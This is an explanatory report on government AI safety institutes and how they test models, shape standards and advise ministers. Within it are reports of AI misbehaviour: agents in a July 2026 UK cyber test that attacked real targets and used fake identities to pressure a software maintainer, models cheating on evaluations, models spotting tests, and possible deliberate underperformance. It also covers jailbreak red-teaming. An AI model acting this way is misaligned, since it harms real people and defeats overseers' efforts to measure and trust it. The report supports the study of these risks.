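# Should AI safety institutes mainly test models, set standards or advise governments?

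## What is an AI safety institute, and what was it set up to do?

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that studies the risks of advanced AI, usually without any power to regulate it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan founded a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one by that autumn: these three, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France. These bodies mostly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

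Official names differ and keep changing. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute ("the UK institute"). The American one ("the US center") has had three names in three years. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

Staff at AI safety institutes test models, help write standards, and advise ministers and companies. Experts who can do any of this are scarce, so a government has to decide which job comes first. The governments that founded the institutes mostly listed these tasks without ranking them.

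### The three functions and their products

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) divides the US center's evaluations into two groups. Automated evaluations measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. National security evaluations test for dual-use cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, meaning those that can serve good or harmful ends.

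The usual product is a report on one named model. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The US center then assessed it, and NIST lists the assessment among the news items on the center's home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Because the weights were public, the center did not need Z.ai's cooperation. Pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release, is harder to arrange because only the developer can supply the model.

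A standard is an agreed, documented way to do or measure something. Institutes mostly contribute to standards at an early stage, by writing guidelines that a formal standard might later adopt. In January 2026 the US center published a draft guideline on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, and it has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft explains how to test models but does not assess whether any particular model is dangerous.

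In November, NIST published a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" is the American government's current term for AI. Uplift is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Advice means giving decision-makers evidence or recommendations that they are free to ignore. Much of it happens in private, so there are fewer public examples. The best early one comes from the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, chaired by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. According to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report (2024), the summit opened with demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team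 that was about to become the UK institute. They were meant to ground the discussion in evidence, but ministers remained free to negotiate as they chose.

### What each function can make others do

A regulator has legal power to demand information, impose requirements or penalise breaches. Testing, standards work and advice do not by themselves give an institute these powers, though some come closer to doing so than others.

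Advisers cannot compel anyone to act. A minister who hears that a model could help an amateur attack a hospital's computers may restrict the model, ask for more evidence or do nothing. Testers are in much the same position, and they also need access to the model. The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions, so a bad test result does not itself block a release. Testers do have some informal leverage. Araujo and colleagues think that government status has probably helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse risk stronger enforcement later.

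Standards come closer to compulsion, but they are voluntary unless someone other than the institute requires them through a law or a contract. Government purchasing is one route, because a developer can ignore a voluntary guideline much more easily than a customer's purchasing rules. NIST lists an agreement under which the US center supports evaluation when the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, buys AI for its USAi service.

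The sources disagree about what evaluations are for. Araujo and colleagues describe them as tests whose results should lead to predefined actions. The UK government defined them as assessments that improve understanding, with no pass or fail and no conditions for deployment. The British definition is the better guide to what an institute without legal power can do. Predefined actions exist where a company has promised them in its safety policy or a legislature has written them into law, but the company or legislature chooses those actions, and the tester only supplies the measurement.

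### From taskforce to institutes

AI safety institutes originated in Britain. In April 2023 the prime minister and the technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Besides research on safety, the taskforce was to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen the country's own AI capabilities. When the government turned it into a permanent institute, it gave the institute the research and the evaluations and left the other two jobs with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

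The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on the second day of the Bletchley summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023. At the summit, twenty-eight countries, among them the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which agreed that AI poses significant risks. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the partners that had agreed to work with the institute.

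The American institute dates from the same month. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) traces it to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave the Commerce Department AI duties that the new institute was to support. An executive order is less secure than a statute because the next president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

The British and American institutes have since been renamed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its third name, in the autumn of 2026, came from a change in federal terminology. Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) reported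 that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while keeping the existing legal definition. By 12 October news reports were calling the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST guidelines from early 2026 therefore refer to AI and those from late 2026 to SI, but both terms mean the same technology.

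The UK institute has also changed departments. The government's page for the AI Security Institute lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, but the institute's own website has continued to name DSIT.

### What the governments asked for

British ministers gave their institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Three core functions followed: to develop and conduct evaluations, to drive foundational safety research, and to facilitate information exchange. They expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

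- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science;
- effects on society, from manipulation to discrimination;
- the security of AI systems and the strength of their safeguards;
- loss of control, where a model might deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The UK government gave three reasons for doing this work inside the state. Developers tested their own models to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests concern national security and require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers could not write good policy for a technology they did not understand. The last reason is an argument for advice, and the others arguably depend on it, because a secret test is of little use until someone with authority learns the result.

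The British plan includes advice only as part of information exchange. The institute was to share findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public, and to report developments in frontier AI to DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, a unit that tracks AI risks for the government. It could also act as a trusted intermediary between companies that competition law and trade secrets keep from talking to each other. It had an even smaller role in standards, which was to support "greater standardisation" of evaluation practice. Ministers hoped testing would provide an early warning system, but cautioned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that its safeguards work.

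The American institute was set up inside NIST, a standards agency, and its plan leaned towards standards from the beginning. Its strategic vision of May 2024 rested on two principles, "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, to articulate, demonstrate and disseminate safety practices, and to support institutions and coordination around AI safety. The first goal included plans to test advanced models before deployment. The second is typical work for a standards agency. The institute soon published a draft guideline on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models.

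A year later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and rewrote the list, giving the center six tasks. The first was to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. The second was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The third and fourth were to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The fifth was to coordinate with defence, energy, intelligence and other agencies. The sixth was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and to secure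 American dominance of international AI standards.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, interprets the change as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The task list partly supports this reading. Work on foreign rivals is prominent, the final task is closer to lobbying than to science, and loss of control is missing from the named risks. But the center kept evaluations and voluntary guidelines, the two things the old institute had been building, intact. The current list on the center's home page is nearly identical to the 2025 one, except that "SI" replaces "AI". The center's work also extends slightly beyond its list, since NIST's recent news includes a set of key practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation.

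None of the six tasks is advising the president or the cabinet. The closest is coordinating with other agencies, for which the center already had a taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes this group, which was set up for national security testing and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Demand for advice still seems to have grown. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official wanted the center's leadership closer to where the government makes AI decisions.

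Japan gave its institute a more modest brief. The institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry, and its stated role is to support the government by conducting surveys on AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards. Of the three founding briefs, only Japan's begins with supporting the rest of government. The institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own, so Araujo and colleagues expected it to adopt evaluations that others had built. One of its early products was a "crosswalk", a document that matches Japan's AI guidelines for business, point by point, with NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

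The European Union's AI Office, which started work in early 2024, is a regulator that also resembles a safety institute. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models, and represents the EU in the international network of institutes. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, among other things. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through the office, and can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines.

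The EU also divides among several bodies the work that a single institute might do elsewhere. The AI Office oversees voluntary codes of practice, which companies can follow as a recognised way of showing that they comply with the Act. Companies that decline must prove compliance in some other, more laborious way, so they have a reason to follow the codes even though they are voluntary. Three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, produce formal "harmonised" standards together with national standards bodies. The Act also provides for a panel of independent experts, who give scientific advice and can alert the office to dangers from particular models, and the Commission has its own science service, the Joint Research Centre.

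| Body | Parent body | Stated functions | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office; DSIT at its founding | Evaluations, foundational safety research, information exchange | None; companies give access voluntarily |
| US center | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Voluntary guidelines and standards, national security evaluations, assessment of foreign systems, contact with industry | None; works through voluntary agreements |
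| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Surveys of AI safety, study of evaluation methods, creation of standards | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Enforcement of the AI Act for general-purpose models, codes of practice, evaluations | Can demand information, order changes and fine |

### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues still offer the most careful account of what these bodies have in common. They call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and find that all three are technical government institutions with no regulatory powers and a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI in general. The EU office does have regulatory powers, so they treat it as a contemporary of the first wave but not part of it.

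The work of the first wave of AI safety institutes can be sorted into research, standards and cooperation. Evaluations are part of all three, so they are not a separate category. Researchers at an institute devise evaluations and try to make them repeatable. Standards work turns the repeatable ones into common protocols. Cooperation also depends on evaluations, since two governments can compare findings on a model only if they have measured something similar.

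Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing and setting standards. Developing a standard means identifying good practice and writing it down, while setting one means turning the text into rules that people can act on and that someone can often enforce. Most institutes only develop standards. The paper found that Britain left setting them to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The American institute wanted to set standards at home and abroad but was only just starting in 2024. The EU had gone furthest, thanks to the AI Act.

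Advice has no heading of its own and would fall mostly under cooperation, which they define as acting as a bridge between governments, industry, researchers and civil society. The cooperation goals they list include the UK institute's aim to test advanced systems "and inform policymakers about their risks". They also discuss institutes that grow too close to industry, and suggest that an institute could keep to scientific work and advise the regulators. A little advice also falls under research, in the recommendations that institutes draw from their findings.

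The omission is understandable, because in 2024 the institutes' visible products were tests, draft guidelines and international meetings, and a private briefing leaves an outside researcher very little to classify. But cooperation is a broad category. It includes summits, agreements between institutes, and the international scientific report on AI risks that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and the UK institute supported. The report's terms excluded policy recommendations. An institute could do all of this well while its own ministers learned little. The UK institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It pursues this advisory purpose mainly by testing models, but the number of models tested doesn't show whether anyone in government understood the results.

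## How does an institute test AI models, and what do the tests achieve?

The UK institute (AISI) provided a good example of government testing when it examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI tested the model before deployment and then published the cyber results in some detail.

Testing begins with an agreement with the developer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the UK institute early access before the Bletchley summit. The US center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The center has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release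 and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers can stop cooperating, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be doing so in Britain, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

Testers then need access to the model. A public chatbot comes with filters that block dangerous requests, so testing the public version would measure the filters as well as the model. Developers therefore often give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards. According to the UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its testers can also switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are programs that detect and block help with hacking. In some cyber tests, they also gave models access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it.

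Testers then choose which risks to examine. The UK institute's first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and how well models work as agents. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step.

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest method. They quickly measure what a model knows, but a model that knows how an attack works may not be able to carry one out.

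Experts also test models by acting as attackers, which is called red teaming. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the UK institute made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is roughly one success in 29 attempts, but every model failed at least once, and a real attacker can keep trying. In February 2026 the institute published a technique that automates the search for jailbreaks and works against the best-defended systems.

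Mythos Preview's most important results came from agent tasks. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". The UK institute has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

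These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many in sequence, so the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

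For comparison, the institute ran earlier models on the same range, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so the limit affected its result.

An older model may be the wrong comparison for deciding whether a new one is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends measuring the risk that a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. A model might add risk by making attacks faster or larger, or by reducing the expertise they require. The range result suggests that someone with access to a weak network could hand many hours of skilled work to the model, but the institute did not measure how far the same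 person would get with ordinary hacking tools.

Finally, the institute gives its findings to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards before a wider release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The developer decides whether to fix anything, so NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements". The institute ended its published report on Mythos Preview with sensible advice to install security updates, control access and keep logs, but it addressed this advice to other organisations, as potential victims, rather than to Anthropic.

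### The record so far

By 5 May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST published the total without a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell from it how many models changed as a result. Much of the center's published work covers open-weight Chinese models, which it can test without an agreement. In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though at least one came out in July.

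The center's first report on the Chinese company DeepSeek came out in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November the center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model scored 40.0% on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but it scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8% on one mathematics test. The center also counted downloads and measured how far the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English). These last measurements fit Lutnick's instructions to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to look for foreign influence, but they have little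 to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Later reports estimated how much warning governments have before open-weight models catch up with the frontier. In April 2026 the US center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. In July the UK institute tested the same model and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks alone, and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different abilities, but a minister who saw only the American figure would expect more time to prepare for hacking with open-weight models than the British tests suggest.

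The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published preliminary results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The table compares its results on The Last Ones with those of other models.

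| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights planned) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

In April, only one model had finished this attack. By late July at least five had, including one that anyone would soon be able to download. Even a very hard test may therefore separate strong models from weak ones for only a few months. The UK institute is already planning ranges with active defenders.

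Some of the best public evidence of the UK institute's work on American models is in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This is decent evidence that the UK institute catches problems developers have missed, since a company has little reason to invent them. It is weaker evidence that the US center doesn't, because its findings may have been classified or left out of the cards.

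In July 2026, the UK institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. The test went wrong in 10 of the runs, when agents unexpectedly used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. Testers counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

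Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute had never seen this kind of risk appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The institute contributed to the incident by leaving internet access open, giving some faulty task instructions, and having no live monitoring built for the test. Its security team noticed only when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

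The institute told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, according to OpenAI, and disclosed it publicly later that month. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. Around the start of October it resumed most evaluations with tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had published a new evaluation of similar behaviour, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

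### DualChem

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, measures a model's judgement as well as its knowledge. Scale developed it with the US center under a research agreement announced in February 2025. Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

The benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts curated them, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous, unlike those in existing benchmarks, which had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Someone who asks how to synthesise a protein, for instance, could use the same process to make something good or bad. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about 50% of the time. The best reached about 67%.

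Scale also compared the models' severity ratings for each question with experts' ratings, and found significant differences. When a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it usually still answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell. They found no such pattern, according to Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project. If that is right, training a model to recognise dangerous questions may not be enough to make it decline them.

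Scale sells testing services and would gain if governments ordered more benchmarks, but other researchers have found something similar. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), another chemistry benchmark, refusals did not depend reliably on chemical risk either. One model, Muse Spark 1.1, refused almost everything, including harmless chemistry, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. *CyberDualEval* (2026) uses 430 cybersecurity tasks, each in three phases from analysing a flaw to exploiting it, and scores how much an answer reduces the work left for an attacker. The models it tested did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

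DualChem's accuracy figures are harder to interpret. A model that answers half the questions correctly might help a novice a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which questions it gets right and what the novice could find elsewhere. Researchers would need to compare people who use the model with people who don't to find out. The results of *onepot-Bench 0* are another reason to treat the accuracy figures with caution, because leading models handled basic questions about molecules reasonably well but struggled with the decisions that laboratory work requires.

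### Inspect and NIST's testing platform

In April 2024 the UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so anyone can use and adapt it. A tester can use Inspect to send prompts to a model, let it use tools, hold a conversation over several turns, and have another model grade the answers. An outside researcher can then rerun the same test without rebuilding the software.

The institute has kept adding to it. In November 2024 it released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in August 2025 a toolkit for running agents in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate them from other systems. Inspect Scout, a more recent tool, helps testers analyse transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. In the autumn of 2026 the institute released Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

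NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, keeps its test data secret instead. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data in a closed environment. This guards against a common problem with public tests, which is that the questions may have been in a model's training data, raising its score without making it more capable. Fenkell gave the same reason for keeping DualChem's questions private.

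Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on safety analysis. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, however, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks have little to do with dangerous capabilities. A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs AITE.

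An institute probably needs both open and secret tests. Other researchers can check an open test, but developers can also train their models on it. A secret test stays valid for longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it.

### Why a government would test models itself

Developers test their own models and hire private evaluators, so a government needs a reason to repeat the work. The best reason is probably that it has classified knowledge, which British ministers cited in 2023. For instance, a realistic test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon depends on knowing which steps are hard for an attacker. The US center's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part.

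Testing also gives officials expertise that they couldn't get from a company's summary. The UK institute has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. In the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and because the institute had measured the models in between, it could recognise Mythos Preview as a step up. The AI Security Institute reports that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. A government that waited for an emergency before hiring testers would have no earlier measurements for comparison.

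Ministers also wanted a check on developers' claims. An institute can run the same tests on rival companies' models with their filters off, as the British and American testers did when they compared Kimi K3 with American models.

### How far to trust a result

Some critics doubt that testing a model reveals much about its safety. *Safety first?* (2024), by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that safety is not a property of a model by itself. Testers of a drug or a car engine know fairly well how people will use it, but developers can build thousands of different products on one model, and the harm depends on the product and its users. Small changes after the test can also alter a model's behaviour, so the version in a product may differ from the one tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators and test products in context.

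This seems right for everyday harms. No cyber range would reveal that a chatbot on a benefits website misleads claimants. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a hacker with an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's product and can strip out the safeguards. The model's raw capability then matters most, and the institutes measure that fairly directly. But the worry about versions has proved justified, because the UK institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview after publishing its first results on the model.

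In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, says older methods check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight. These methods miss serious mistakes the agent makes along the way. The article adds that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

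The UK institute does examine the steps a model takes, and its findings support Kapoor's concern. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff used a separate model to review everything the tested models did in a set of cyber tasks. They counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models did so, in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked the system running the test. A tester who checked only whether a model found the flag could have mistaken successful cheating for hacking skill.

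To deal with cheating by models, AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result. It has found no easy substitute. When its staff asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often left it out. The institute also lacked full access to that reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Reading by hand is slow, and AISI warns that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time to do it properly.

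A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In April 2026 the UK institute described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. After the July incident, investigators could not establish how far the agent involved had treated its surroundings as fictional.

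How much this matters depends on the kind of test. A high score on a hacking task, for example, is good evidence of capability, because a model cannot pass a task beyond its ability unless it cheats. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have failed on purpose. The problem is worst for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave badly elsewhere. In December 2025 the UK institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, but nobody yet has a way to rule it out.

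This makes it risky to treat a good result as a safety certificate. The UK institute has never offered one, and it is careful about what it concludes from its results. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. The institute warned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The institute also said it could not tell from the model's successes whether it would get into a well-defended company, because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

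Anyone who reads the full report will see these warnings, but a customer who hears only that the government tested a model may assume that the model passed. Differences between the institutes' methods add to the confusion. Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted models to the UK institute and objected that its methods did not match those of the US center.

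## How does an institute shape standards, and how far does its authority go?

A shared standard would answer that objection, because a developer could then expect the same test in London and Washington. An institute can write the test by itself, but other bodies decide whether anyone has to use it.

### From a test method to a binding rule

A rule about AI testing can begin as one group's method. Other testers adopt it, an agency writes it into a guideline, a standards organisation turns the guideline into a formal standard, and a law, regulator or purchasing contract then requires it. The table shows these stages for a possible requirement that developers test whether a model can help with cyberattacks before release.

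| Stage | What it would look like for cyberattack testing | Who decides | Can a developer ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | A simulated company network that the model tries to take over | The institute | Yes |
| Shared method | Agreement among institutes on how to run such tests and report the results | The institutes jointly | Yes |
| Guideline | Published advice to measure how much a model helps attackers | The institute or its parent agency | Yes |
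| Consensus standard | A formal text on what a competent cyber test includes | Members of a standards organisation | Yes |
| Adoption | A law, regulator or contract that demands a test to that standard | A legislature, regulator or buyer | Only by risking a penalty or losing the sale |

The UK institute completed the first stage when it built The Last Ones, its simulated company network. It did not need approval from a standards body.

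Institutes have to negotiate shared methods with each other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The UK has coordinated the network since December 2025, when DSIT (2025) announced the role. The UK institute's test results seem to have attracted partners. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

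The US center has more control over the guideline stage because it drafts the text, invites comments and decides what to change. In its guidance on misuse, it already asks developers to measure how much a model helps attackers.

An institute loses control over a standard at the consensus stage. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as the best-established standards bodies for AI. Both are private organisations made up of national delegations with equal votes, and they run a joint subcommittee on AI. Each country has one representative in ISO, usually its national standards body. An institute can advise that representative or supply an expert for a working group, but it has no vote of its own.

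In Europe, ETSI published a cybersecurity standard for AI on 15 January 2026. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, it has 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The standard is meant to protect AI systems from attackers, who might, for example, corrupt a model's training data. A model could meet it in full and still help its user break into a hospital's computers, so the cyberattack requirement would need a different text.

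Fort notes that the contents of a formal standard can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. Australia has done this with an older ETSI standard on internet-connected consumer devices. Under its Cyber Security Act 2024, rules that took effect on 4 March 2026 make manufacturers meet security requirements drawn from the standard, which ETSI had no power to make compulsory there itself.

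The EU took the stages in a different order. Araujo and colleagues list "state of the art model evaluations" among the AI Act duties that harmonised standards are meant to specify, so a provider can be legally required to test before any consensus standard defines an adequate test.

### NIST's voluntary guidelines

NIST works by persuasion. It brings together companies, researchers and other agencies, looks for gaps in existing practice, and publishes guidelines that industry can develop into standards. In its recent work on AI incidents, NIST held a workshop that more than 400 people joined, published a report on their comments, and now plans to revise its core guidance on responding to computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST is also planning voluntary principles for cases in which a highly capable agent goes beyond its task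 during training or evaluation, as agents did in the UK institute's July incident.

A voluntary guideline can spread to other countries. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Without any treaty or consensus body, Japan then harmonised its AI guidelines for business with the framework and published a crosswalk showing how the two correspond.

The US center began its guideline on deliberate misuse in 2024. It published a first draft that July, received comments from more than 70 experts, and released a second draft in January 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven objectives for developers:

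- identify how people might misuse the model;
- plan how to manage the risk;
- protect the model from unauthorised access;
- measure the risk of misuse;
- reduce the risk before deployment;
- monitor misuse and respond to it;
- disclose how the company does all this.

A developer applying these objectives to cyberattacks would measure what its model adds to the tools hackers already have, and strengthen the safeguards if the result was worrying. But developers may meet each objective in whatever way they consider appropriate and proportionate, so two companies could both follow the guideline and run quite different cyber tests.

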